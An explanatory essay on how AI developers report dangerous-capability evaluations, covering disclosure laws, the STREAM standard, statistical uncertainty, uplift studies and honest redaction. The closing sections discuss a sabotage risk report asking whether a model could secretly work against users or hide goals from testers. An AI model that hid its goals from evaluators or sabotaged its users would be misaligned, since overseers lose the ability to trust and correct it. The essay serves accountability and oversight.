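Companies can avoid a legal duty to keep their more ambitious promises by putting them in a separate document. OpenAI names its Frontier Governance Framework as the document that meets the requirement in California's Senate Bill 53. Its promise to publish the reasoning behind each deployment is in the Preparedness Framework, so the duty to comply probably doesn't cover it. The Frontier Governance Framework does state that OpenAI publishes "details" of its assessments at launch, but that is much vaguer. Anthropic also says that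 it deals with Senate Bill 53 in a separate compliance framework, so the duty probably doesn't cover its list of contents for Risk Reports either.

This separation may protect the more ambitious promises, which lawyers might otherwise remove to limit liability. But whether a regulator could enforce a promise depends on which document it comes from. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies to both documents.

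The law doesn't require a transparency report for models that a company uses only internally. The duty to publish one begins when a developer makes a model available to others, and giving it to an outside evaluator for testing doesn't count. Large developers send summaries of the risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the law exempts those summaries from public records requests. Anthropic's voluntary policy gives the public more information about these risks than the law does.

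### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose models posing "systemic risk", and these companies can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code separates what a company tells the regulator from what it tells the public.

The regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, receives a full Model Report. The Code is far more specific about the methods this report must describe than California's law is about methods. The company must give the results of its relevant evaluations and describe how it ran and scored them, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human baselines where there are any. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. These requirements cover most of an evaluation method, and the samples let the AI Office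 look at what the model did instead of relying on a score.

The public gets much less information. Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, companies should publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports, but only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary of a Model Report has to give high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards, but it doesn't have to explain how the company ran the tests.

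OpenAI describes its twenty-page Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of a Safety and Security Framework that it maintains under the Code. The summary may therefore leave out some of what OpenAI has told the regulator about its methods.

OpenAI also says that it will decide every six months whether to update the Model Report for its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. These exceptions are sensible for a report filed with a regulator, but they mean that a change to a test won't by itself lead to a new report.

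In the passage that METR quotes, the Code requires companies to divide each systemic risk into "measurable" tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI has three tiers for cyberattacks and says that it uses them as measurable thresholds, but it describes them in words, with no tests or scores. The highest tier is worded almost the same as the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold, which Astra has now reached. Unless OpenAI has added a tier since May 2026, its best model has reached every cyber tier in its public framework.

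There may be no test to publish for harmful manipulation, such as running influence operations. OpenAI considers its approach exploratory and believes monitoring a model after release may work better than evaluating it beforehand.

### New York

The version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing. Neither California's law nor the public part of the EU Code contains a requirement as demanding.

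New York's governor signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that would bring it much closer to California's law. California's law has no replication duty, so the amendments probably removed New York's. Many summaries describe the June version, so the duty should be cited as current law only if it appears in the amended text.

Even the June version would have required companies only to keep this record, not to publish it. That would still have been valuable, because without a complete record a company may be unable to reconstruct its own test a year later, after the model has changed and the staff have left. Companies often have good reasons not to publish test items, but those reasons don't apply to keeping a record that a regulator or auditor could use.

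### What the public has no right to see

A very short report could probably satisfy the wording of California's law on assessments. For example, a large developer might write that it tested whether its model could help with biological weapons, using an internal benchmark and a red-teaming exercise that included one outside organisation, and that the model didn't reach the company's threshold. A few more sentences would cover the other risks if the company had done similar work on them.

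Readers of such a report wouldn't know how many questions the benchmark had, whether the tested version refused to answer them, or how experts would have scored. They also wouldn't know what result would have led the company to decide differently. Neither California's law nor the public part of the EU Code clearly requires a company to reveal any of this, and the amended New York law probably doesn't either.

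The same is true of test items, grading code and the model's answers. The EU's AI Office can see samples of the answers, but the public has no right to see them. A company also doesn't have to publish a complete list of the tests it ran.

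## How to describe an evaluation so that others can judge it

The laws let developers decide how much to publish about a test, so a developer who wants to describe one well needs a standard from elsewhere. The most detailed standard for dangerous-capability evaluations is STREAM, published in August 2025 after its designers consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six categories: threat relevance, test construction and grading, elicitation, performance, baseline, and interpretation.

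For each criterion, a report earns half a point if it meets a minimum requirement and a full point if it also meets the further requirements. The designers consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it earns the full point on every criterion.

STREAM covers benchmarks on chemical and biological risks. It counts only what is in the model report, so a link to the paper that introduced a benchmark earns no credit. It also grades only the reporting, so a clear description of a poor test can earn full marks, and a high score is no evidence that a model is safe.

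Version 1 appears to be the only version so far, though its designers expected to revise it. A newer framework, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), adds some useful items, such as a way to issue corrections after publication.

Government institutes have published guidance too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AAIMES), which brings together nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* for outside evaluators who run automated tests. Its shorter post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, applies to evaluations of any kind and asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, a topic STREAM covers only in part. In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft guidance until March 2026. All of this guidance is voluntary, and STREAM is the easiest to use as a checklist.

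### Threat relevance

Readers need to know what danger a test is meant to assess to judge whether it is a good test. At a minimum, the developer's report must identify the kind of person who might misuse the model, the route they might take (such as a known virus), and the AI abilities that would help them. For full credit, the developer must also link each test to a particular threat, justify the choice of test, and mention any major difference between the test and the real task.

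STREAM's sample text describes a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree, trying to make one of the most dangerous known pathogens. That much detail lets a biologist object that the questions are too academic or that the group would get stuck at a different step.

Evaluators can no longer safely assume that the threat is a novice. In its review of the chemical and biological risk rating for Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR explains that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds who want to make known weapons. Anthropic's assessment therefore focuses on whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. A test of routine laboratory troubleshooting was useful for assessing how much a model helps novices, but it can't settle whether the model can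 do what an expert does or speed up an expert's work.

The developer must also explain what a score could show. At minimum, it must state whether the result could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability, or state that the test played no part in the risk assessment. For full credit, it must give the score ranges that would count as evidence, explain why it chose them, and say whether it chose them before running the test.

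A test often gives much stronger evidence in one direction than in the other. In another of STREAM's invented examples, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. If a model scores below 60%, it very probably lacks expert-level skill, because answering the questions is easier than helping with real laboratory work. A score above 60% is only weak evidence that the model has the skill.

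The report needs at least one sample question with an answer. Developers can redact the hazardous parts as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. Publishing a single question adds little risk that the test will end up in training data. For full credit, developers must also state whether the sample is typical, for example by giving its difficulty rank among the questions.

### Test construction and grading

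This category has nine criteria, though some apply only to tests with human graders and others only to tests that a model grades.

| What to report | Minimum | Needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | How many the model attempted | If the testers used only part of a test, its full size and how they chose the part |
| Format and scoring | The form of the answers, such as multiple choice | Scoring details that could affect the result, and any change from the test designers' recommended method |
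| Answer key | Who designed the test, plus the qualifications of whoever wrote the key if the developer made or changed it | How anyone checked the key, and what happened to ambiguous questions |
| Human graders | Their qualifications and employers, their instructions, whether grading was blind, and whether they agreed | How many there were, how the testers recruited them, how they settled disagreements, and a statistic for agreement |
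| Automated grader | Which model it was, its instructions, and whether anyone checked its grades | Changes made to the model, a sample prompt, how many times it graded each answer, and a statistic for agreement |

Automated grading needs particular care because its errors can all bias the results in the same direction. Models sometimes recognise answers from their own model family and grade them more generously. The AAIMES Network warns that a model counting refusals may also misclassify them systematically, and suggests that people spot-check its work.

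The answer format can determine whether a test detects any progress. For its o3 model report, OpenAI used a multiple-choice version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%, which suggests that o3 was no better at troubleshooting virology experiments.

SecureBio recommends a harder form, in which the model must identify every correct option. When SecureBio tested o1 and o3 this way, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) suggest in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that scores on the easier form may have reached their ceiling and so could no longer show the difference between the models.

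| Model | Choose one correct answer | Identify all correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 59% | 35% |
| o3 | 59% | 44% |

OpenAI did state which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report. The question sets also differed slightly, so the format may not explain the whole change. But a reader who saw only the two scores of 59% would have reached the wrong conclusion about o3, and a sentence on the limits of the easier format would have helped. OpenAI has since made the format clearer. *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) includes a test called "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting" in its contents list.

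### Elicitation

A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. At a minimum, they should report how they prompted the model, how they sampled its answers, which tools and software it had, and whether they fine-tuned it. For full credit, they must describe these methods in detail, including how they designed the prompts, what data they used for fine-tuning, and the limits on computing time.

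Sampling shows why a short list isn't enough. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering any question correctly on one attempt. If the testers allow five independent attempts and count the best one, the model will answer about 92% of the questions correctly, because the chance of failing all five times is 0.6^5, or about 8%. Both scores are legitimate, but the lower one is closer to what someone gets by asking once, and the higher one is closer to what someone gets by asking several times if they can recognise a correct answer.

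The opposite mistake is to tune the prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, which can make the model look more capable than it is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential errors in elicitation. As a starting point, it recommends using a handful of questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. It also recommends that testers record the settings they tried and rejected.

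A small benchmark can't easily be split this way. With 33 questions, the final score would come from about ten, too few for a useful estimate. The testers could tune on a similar test instead, or accept some overfitting and disclose it. Overfitting is the less dangerous error in a safety test, but it still misleads anyone who compares models.

The developer must also identify the version tested, stating at least whether it was identical to the released model and whether it had the full set of safeguards. If the developer tested only an earlier or different version, it must estimate how that version's abilities compare with the released model's to receive full credit.

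### Testing with and without safeguards

STREAM has a separate criterion for safeguards. At a minimum, the developer must state which safeguards were active in each test and whether the testers tried to get around them. For full credit, it must also say how hard they tried, such as the number of hours spent, or why they didn't try. The developer should also report how many questions the model refused. The developer can leave out details that would help attackers, as long as it shares them with an independent party, such as a government institute.

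Ideally, developers run the tests without safeguards, to see what an attacker could get after a jailbreak, and again with safeguards, to see what an ordinary user would get.

Testing only the finished product can also miss a weakness in the model itself. With the full production safeguards on, GPT-6.2 Astra always refused to help evade DNA screening, so SecureBio could see the model's own low refusal rate only with the classifiers off.

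Testing only without safeguards also has a drawback, because the fine-tuning that removes refusals can damage other abilities. In two chemical and biological tests of o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them. A developer who published only the scores from the version without safeguards would have understated what the model could do.

### Performance and its uncertainty

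When reporting results, a developer must at minimum give the statistic that best represents the model's performance, with a measure of uncertainty. The mean score is usually suitable for multiple-choice tests. On open-ended tasks, the highest score matters too, because a single dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm. For full credit, the developer must also justify the choice of statistic, present the numbers in text, a table or a labelled graph, and state how many times it ran the test.

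A common measure of uncertainty is the 95% margin of error. If a model answers a proportion *p* of *n* questions correctly, the simple formula is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private benchmark of 33 questions about biological weapons. Suppose a model scored 80% on a test of that size. The 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 33), or about 14 percentage points either way, so the model's true score on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 94%. If the developer had decided that a score of 75% would be a cause for concern, it couldn't tell from this result whether the model's true score was above or below that threshold.

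Quadrupling the number of questions would halve the margin. Repeating the same 33 questions would help much less. It would average out the randomness in the model's answers, but the test would still cover only those questions. The formula treats them as a random sample of all the questions the testers could have asked. Experts who write a test rarely choose questions at random, so the real uncertainty may be larger.

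The simple formula is also unreliable on short tests and at very high scores. If a model answered all 33 questions correctly, the formula would give a margin of zero, which is absurd. A better method, the Wilson interval, would give a range of about 90% to 100%. For a score of 80% on the same test, it gives 64% to 90%. The AAIMES Network's example, a range of 74% to 89% for a model that scores 83% on 100 questions, fits this method better than the simple formula. Developers should therefore name the method they used.

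The network adds that a second model with a score of 87% might be no better than the first, because the two ranges overlap. Overlap is only a rough guide, though. If the developer gave both models the same test, comparing their results question by question can reveal smaller differences.

The last performance criterion covers tests under other conditions, such as different tools or safeguards. At a minimum, the developer must report the results of these tests or state that it ran none. For full credit, it must give the statistics for each condition or explain why it tested only one. These requirements make it harder for a developer to run a test several ways and publish only the most convenient result.

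### Baselines

Human performance is often the most useful comparison, as long as readers know who the humans were and what they had to do. A minimal description gives the number of people, their qualifications, their scores, how long they had and what resources they could use. A description that earns full credit also gives the uncertainty in their scores, how the testers recruited and motivated them, how long they spent on a typical question, and any differences between their test and the model's.

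Effort matters for people as well as models. Experts who were badly paid or rushed will score too low, which makes the model look more dangerous by comparison than it is. If all the experts came from one research group, their scores may not represent the field.

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. This showed that the new model was somewhat better, but not whether it was capable enough to be a concern. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is flawed, as they disclose, because the experts took the harder version of the virology test and Gemini took the easier one.

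A developer who has no human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison. Full credit requires evidence for the explanation, a justification of the alternative, and a statement of the alternative's main uncertainties. A human baseline might be too expensive or legally difficult, or uninformative because earlier models already beat experts easily. Comparing a model with its predecessors is cheap, but it can hide a gradual rise in risk, since each model may be only slightly more capable than one the company has already released.

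### Interpretation and assumptions

The final category has five criteria on how the developer moved from the results to a decision. The developer can meet them once for the whole set of chemical and biological tests.

| What to report | Minimum | Needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The model's abilities and risk level, and what the developer did as a result | How much each test contributed, and any other important evidence |
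| What would have changed it | The results that would have led to a different conclusion | Whether the developer registered these in advance, publicly or with a credible third party |
| Forecast | How performance might improve over the next 3–6 months, or 12–24 months as well if the weights will be public | The reasoning, and when a later model might reach an important threshold |
| Time for review | Some statement of how long the safety team had before release | A rough figure |
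| Disagreement | Whether there were notable doubts or disputes | A summary of them and how the company dealt with them |

The most valuable of the five criteria is probably that a developer should say what would have changed its conclusion, because otherwise it can explain away any result. The developer can still depart from what it published, as long as it explains why.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 partly achieves this. Anthropic had rated an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, as unable to give the help with novel weapons described in Anthropic's higher threshold, and had identified weaknesses that it considered disqualifying. It gave Opus 5.5 the same rating, partly because the new model hadn't improved on several of those weaknesses. A reader can infer that fixing them might change the rating, but the summary doesn't specify how many would have to be fixed, or by how much.

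The time for review is easy to overlook, but a rushed team has little chance to act on a bad result. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its first findings on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated variants a week later, received the final report on 13 November and released the model on 17 November. Readers can tell from these dates that the tests came early enough for OpenAI to fix a problem, but that it had only four days to consider the final report.

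Developers should also state the assumptions that connect a score to a conclusion. STREAM has no separate criterion for these, although several of its criteria bring them out. For example, a claim that a model is too weak to help a novice build a weapon might assume that:

- the test is easier than the real task
- the tested version is at least as capable as the released one
- attackers won't find much better elicitation methods than the testers did
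- the people who pose the threat have no more skill than the report supposes.

Readers can then challenge the assumption they find least convincing without rejecting the whole assessment. They can also see when the developer should revisit the conclusion. If someone publishes a new technique that greatly improves the model's performance, the third assumption has failed, and an earlier reassuring result is no longer reliable.

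### How three reports from 2025 compared

Reed and colleagues, who helped design STREAM, applied it in October 2025 to three model reports from that spring: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4, and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports available, and the companies had written them before STREAM existed.

For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately and wrote down their reasons. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote. They also sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams for comment. Only one analyst initially scored the Gemini report because time was short, though all three authors discussed it afterwards.

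Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so Reed and colleagues used a total of 23. For 16 of these, at least one report met the minimum, and for eight of those 16, at least one received full credit. But no single test met close to 16 criteria.

| Model report | Test | Criteria met at least in part | Criteria that applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA | 11 | 20 |
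| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 | 22 |
| Claude 4 | Best-reported test | 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best-reported tests | 5 | 19 |

Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology results but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the baseline but no confidence intervals. Each could have improved its report by adding what the others included, often with a sentence or two from the paper that introduced the benchmark.

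None of the reports met the other seven criteria. Most notably, none included a sample question, full details of elicitation, or specific results that would have changed the conclusion about risk. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests, but it didn't explain how the results would combine to produce a higher rating.

The missing sample questions were a particular problem for Anthropic's private 33-question benchmark. Anthropic wrote that the benchmark tested knowledge of biological weapons and of "specific steps of the weaponization pathway", but readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, which are very different abilities.

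These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Three reports from one spring were a small sample even then, and Reed and colleagues accept that others could reasonably score the reports differently. Their overall impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time.

### Applying the criteria to a benchmark from late 2026

EUREKA-Bench, one of OpenAI's internal tests in the GPT-6.2 model report, measures whether a model can invent new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. Turner quotes the paragraph where OpenAI introduces it.

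The paragraph does well on threat relevance. It explains that scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate, and why OpenAI thinks the test is a useful proxy for this ability. It also describes the test as exploratory, which warns readers not to treat the score as decisive. It doesn't identify who might misuse the ability, but STREAM allows a developer to do that once for the whole report.

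OpenAI lists the tasks' subjects, which include enzyme function, protein stability and gene regulation. It measures how accurately the model's method predicts held-out results and grades the method's novelty separately. OpenAI's paragraph leaves out the number of tasks and who grades novelty. Novelty is a matter of judgement, so readers need to know whether the grader was an expert or another model, and how often two graders would agree.

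Accuracy also needs a baseline, which the paragraph doesn't mention. The obvious one is the best existing method for each task, because a model that invents a method that performs worse than the standard one has shown some creativity but hasn't achieved much.

This paragraph still has two of the three gaps from 2025, since it gives no sample task and doesn't describe elicitation. The third gap, the lack of any stated results that would have changed the conclusion, matters less for an exploratory test. OpenAI may fill some of these gaps elsewhere in the model report, and STREAM would credit it for that. A reviewer should look first for the number of tasks, the novelty grader, the baseline and the elicitation settings, because the score means little without them.

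For Bio-Probe, another exploratory test in the same report, OpenAI does state the number of experimental results, 21, so readers can estimate the uncertainty. If the model were right about 70% of them, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points. Readers would also need to know how many of the experiments had supported their hypothesis. If 15 had, a model could be right 71% of the time by always predicting success, without using any biology.

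### What an uplift study must add

The participants, the comparison group and the laboratory can all distort the result of an uplift study. STREAM includes only preliminary advice on such studies, based on interviews with people who have run them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports one of the largest trials of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone on laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus from its genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

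Those percentages represent only four or five people in each group. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with the AI group's true completion rate being anywhere from about nine percentage points lower than the other group's to six points higher. Six points higher would mean that AI roughly doubled the rate. A study like this needs to report how large an effect it could have detected, since readers could otherwise take "no significant difference" as proof that the models didn't help.

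On the cell culture task alone, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that was close to statistical significance. Readers need to know which outcome the researchers chose in advance as the main one. Otherwise, a company could emphasise the full set of tasks to reassure the public, and a critic could emphasise cell culture.

The report must also define "novice" and explain how the researchers recruited participants. Company employees are convenient participants, but they may have more technical skill than the people in the threat scenario. Motivation also matters, because a terrorist may persist for months while a participant may give up after a bad week. Readers therefore need to know how much the researchers paid participants, including any bonuses, and how long the study lasted.

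It is hard to limit the comparison group to "the internet alone" because search engines now include AI answers and participants can use a chatbot at home. Researchers should report which sites and tools they blocked, how they monitored compliance, and any violations they found. If people in the comparison group secretly used AI, the study would underestimate how much AI helps.

For the AI group, the report should state which models participants used, whether the safeguards were on, and what training they received. Novices may not realise that they can upload a photograph of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. But a training session that also teaches some biology gives the AI group an unfair advantage, so it is safer to train both groups. Shared equipment can also affect the result, since one person's contaminated workspace can ruin another's samples.

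The researchers must also explain how the tasks differ from the real threat. For safety, participants may work with a harmless substitute that is easier or harder to handle than a dangerous virus. A study can follow the whole process or examine one step closely, but doing both well is difficult.

Hong and colleagues put the date of the models in their title, which is good practice because the result applies only to those models. A developer who cites the trial in a late-2026 model report should explain why it still applies to a newer model, or present it only as evidence about the older ones.

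## What to withhold and how to disclose that it was withheld

Developers can publish most of what belongs in a good description of an evaluation without helping anyone build a weapon. When McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM, they changed or removed any criteria that the experts they consulted flagged as too sensitive. The remaining criteria include the number of questions, the answer format and how graders settled disagreements. A developer would need an unusually good reason to keep any of these secret.

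### What each reason for secrecy can justify

An information hazard is a detail that would help an attacker, such as a step in making a weapon. An attention hazard is publicity that points an attacker towards a promising route, even if every fact in the report is already public. Other common reasons for withholding details are to keep test questions out of training data, to protect trade secrets, national security or privacy, and to comply with contracts.

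| Reason | What it can justify removing | What it can't justify removing |
|---|---|---|
| Help to an attacker | Hazardous questions and answers, names of pathogens, working ways around safeguards | Number and format of questions, grading procedure |
| Attention to a dangerous route | The exact technique tested, the full threat scenario | The broad field, the kind of attacker, the existence of the test |
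| Trade secrets | Custom software, fine-tuning data, details of training | Which version was tested, whether the testers fine-tuned it, roughly how hard they tried |
| National security | Classified material and anything else the government restricts | The company's own unclassified methods |
| Contracts | A supplier's private questions | Number of questions, scoring, who wrote the answer key |
| Privacy | Names of graders and participants | How many there were, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them |

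STREAM includes an invented example of a redacted question about how to enhance a pathogen by genetic modification. The published version hides the pathogen, the trait and the protocol, but shows that the protocol has four steps and is about 600 words long. It also ranks the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty. A biologist can tell from this that the model had to plan a procedure rather than just recall a fact.

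Grading instructions need similar treatment because they often contain the correct answers. STREAM accepts a redacted version or a short description. The published report can still include the number of graders and how they resolved disagreements.

Of the reasons to withhold information, attention hazards are the easiest to overuse, since almost any fact about a dangerous test could draw attention to something. If a company's framework already names biological weapons as a risk, reporting that it asked a model 50 questions about virology draws little new attention. The company has a much better case for withholding the specific technique at which the model was surprisingly good.

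*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) points out that under the Seoul commitments, a company can't withhold a trade secret just because it is sensitive, but must also weigh the benefit to society of disclosing it. In an evaluation, the most valuable secret is often the elicitation, because software that brings out a model's full ability in a test might also improve a product. But readers don't need the software itself to judge whether the testers made a serious effort.

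A contract is a weaker reason to withhold evaluation details than a national security restriction, because the developer chose to sign it. A supplier can reasonably insist on keeping its questions private, but the developer can negotiate the right to describe the test before agreeing to use it. A developer that tests a model with classified material may have no choice about what it publishes.

### Giving different readers different amounts

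A detail too sensitive to publish may be safe to share with a government institute or a few vetted researchers. Under graded disclosure, each group receives as much as it can safely handle. In Belfield's cybersecurity example, a company tells the public whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tells its government which security level it has reached and what measures it uses.

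The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* applies this idea to biology tests. It reflects the early thinking of the Forum's member companies, which have an interest in keeping some of this information private. An asterisk in its table marks information whose tier may depend on the results.

| Tier | Who receives it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Everyone | Research question, scientific field, high-level methods, participants' backgrounds, models tested\*, example tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\*, limitations, and full methods and results for public benchmarks |
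| 2. Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key suppliers and third-party facilitators | Full threat scenarios\*, in-depth methods, detailed interpretation of results\*, elicitation\* |
| 3. Private | Those responsible for safeguarding the model, such as its developer and sometimes government agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model\*, training data, private test sets |

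The public tier includes at least one example question for each benchmark, with any hazardous parts redacted, and human baselines for studies with human participants. Following this advice would have filled one of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found in the 2025 model reports.

The Forum is more cautious about elicitation. It acknowledges that many experts want developers to publish their techniques, but it didn't find enough agreement to put them in the public tier. It suggests that developers could publish the number of hours they spent or the general approach, such as giving the model tools. This is a reasonable minimum, but it is less detail than STREAM requires for full credit. Two teams could each spend 100 hours on elicitation and get very different results.

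The Forum also recommends sharing the detailed methods of uplift studies only within trusted networks or keeping them private. That seems too cautious as a general rule. OpenAI published the method of its 2024 study, and developers can withhold a hazardous laboratory protocol while still publishing the design of the experiment.

Belfield warns that exchanging commercially sensitive information directly with competing developers may raise competition-law concerns, and suggests passing the information through a third party or a government process.

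Results can change what is safe to publish. If a test exposes a weakness that someone could exploit, the Forum advises keeping it private until the developer has fixed it, or for a set period such as 12 months. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check the claim. If the model has crossed a threshold, the developer might publish little more than the overall level of risk.

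If a company withholds more detail about tests with worrying results, the omissions hint at those results. When it describes five reassuring tests in detail and gives the sixth a single line, readers, including attackers, will guess that the sixth went badly. The public also gets the least information about the most dangerous models. A company can reduce both problems by deciding before a test which parts of the method it will withhold whatever the result, and making exceptions only for specific weaknesses it discovers.

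### How to omit something honestly

A developer that removes part of a method should:

1. mark the place where something is missing and give its approximate length
2. describe the kind of information and the reason for removing it
3. keep the complete original, with its date and version
4. show the original to an independent party and publish that party's attestation, a statement of what it saw and what it concluded.

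For example, a developer might write: "We fine-tuned the model for this test. We have removed a one-page description of the fine-tuning data because it could help someone restore abilities that our safeguards block. A government institute has read the page and considers the fine-tuning adequate." Readers then know that fine-tuning took place and that someone competent has checked it, without learning what was in the data.

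Under STREAM, a developer loses no credit for leaving out sensitive details if its model report confirms that it shared those details with an independent party, and that party provides an attestation about them. A general statement that an institute "tested the model" wouldn't be enough, because the institute might never have seen the missing details.

The most useful attestations also state whether the withheld material would change a reader's view of the risk. An independent party can state this without revealing the material, and should disclose whether the developer could have blocked the statement.

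### California's rule and Anthropic's rule

The redaction rules in California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) each include part of this procedure.

| | Senate Bill 53 | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Documents covered | Those a developer publishes to comply with the law | Risk Reports |
| Accepted reasons | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with federal or state law | Legal compliance (including contracts), intellectual property, public safety, privacy, and other reasons it doesn't list |
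| How much it may remove | Only what is "necessary" for those reasons | Anthropic aims to minimise redactions |
| What readers learn | The "character and justification" of the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | That each redaction exists, usually with a brief reason |
| What happens to the original | The developer keeps the unredacted information for five years | At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, but the redaction rule sets no retention period |
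| Outside review | The redaction rule requires none | Required in some cases |

California's rule is stricter about the reasons for withholding information. A contract with a supplier isn't on its list of accepted reasons, so a developer would have to show that the information was also a trade secret or met another reason on the list. Five years is also long enough for an investigator to compare the public version with the original well after the company has replaced the model. But the rule doesn't give the public or outside researchers a right to see the original.

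The larger gap is that the duty to explain applies only when a developer "redacts information in a document". Senate Bill 53 requires summaries of risk assessments, and a detail that was never in the summary probably doesn't count as a redaction. A company could therefore publish a short, unredacted summary and reveal less than a company that publishes a long report with several redactions.

In July 2026, Anthropic made disclosing each redaction a requirement, although it says it already did so in its previous Risk Report. The same update reduced access to the report inside the company. Previously, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to receive the fully unredacted report, but now most of them may receive a minimally redacted one. Anthropic says some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

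Anthropic calls a report "significantly redacted" if it leaves out information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important for judging the overall risk. The omissions must also be serious enough that someone who read only the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agreed with Anthropic's conclusions. This definition is good because it depends on how important the missing text is, not how long it is. Leaving out one number could matter more than leaving out ten pages about office security.

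However, Anthropic must obtain an external review only if a report is significantly redacted and also covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. A report on a model that had crossed only a biological weapons threshold could be significantly redacted without requiring a review. Anthropic's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, its board, or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate oversight body) decides whether a report meets the definition. The trust can also request a review of any Risk Report.

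### A redaction in the Claude Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, assesses whether the model might secretly work against the people using it. In one passage, Anthropic argues that the model could not hide a secret goal across many tests because it makes too many ordinary mistakes, such as getting dates wrong and accidentally deleting files. A footnote to that argument reads, "Some content redacted here for intellectual property protection."

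The footnote gives the location of the missing text and the reason for withholding it. It doesn't give the text's length or indicate whether it describes a test, a result or a training method. Adding a phrase such as "two sentences about training" might have given readers much more information without revealing the secret.

Anthropic gave METR its unredacted sabotage risk report. In the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR counted five redactions, four for intellectual property and one for public safety, and mostly supported them. It found that one of the four covered commercially sensitive material but no intellectual property, and that "public safety and operational security" would have been a more accurate label for the fifth. It concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving public understanding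 of the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

METR's review is particularly helpful for the passage about mistakes, which Anthropic uses to support a broader claim that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from its testers. METR had seen all the redacted text and was still uncertain about this claim. Without the review, readers of the public version might have wondered whether the redacted text would settle the matter.

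Other redactions reveal less. One entry in the contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report reads only "[Appendix redacted]", without giving the appendix's subject.

### When the company judges its own secrecy

The main objection to all these rules is that the company decides what to hide and may benefit from hiding it. Describing a test that went badly could be embarrassing as well as dangerous, and readers can't tell which reason led the company to redact the description.

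According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic had one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, check the draft of its August 2026 Risk Report for omissions and excessive redactions. The review criticised Anthropic for redacting an entire incident that was among the most informative about alignment, and suggested that it could have published a more abstract account. Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair, but still left the incident out.

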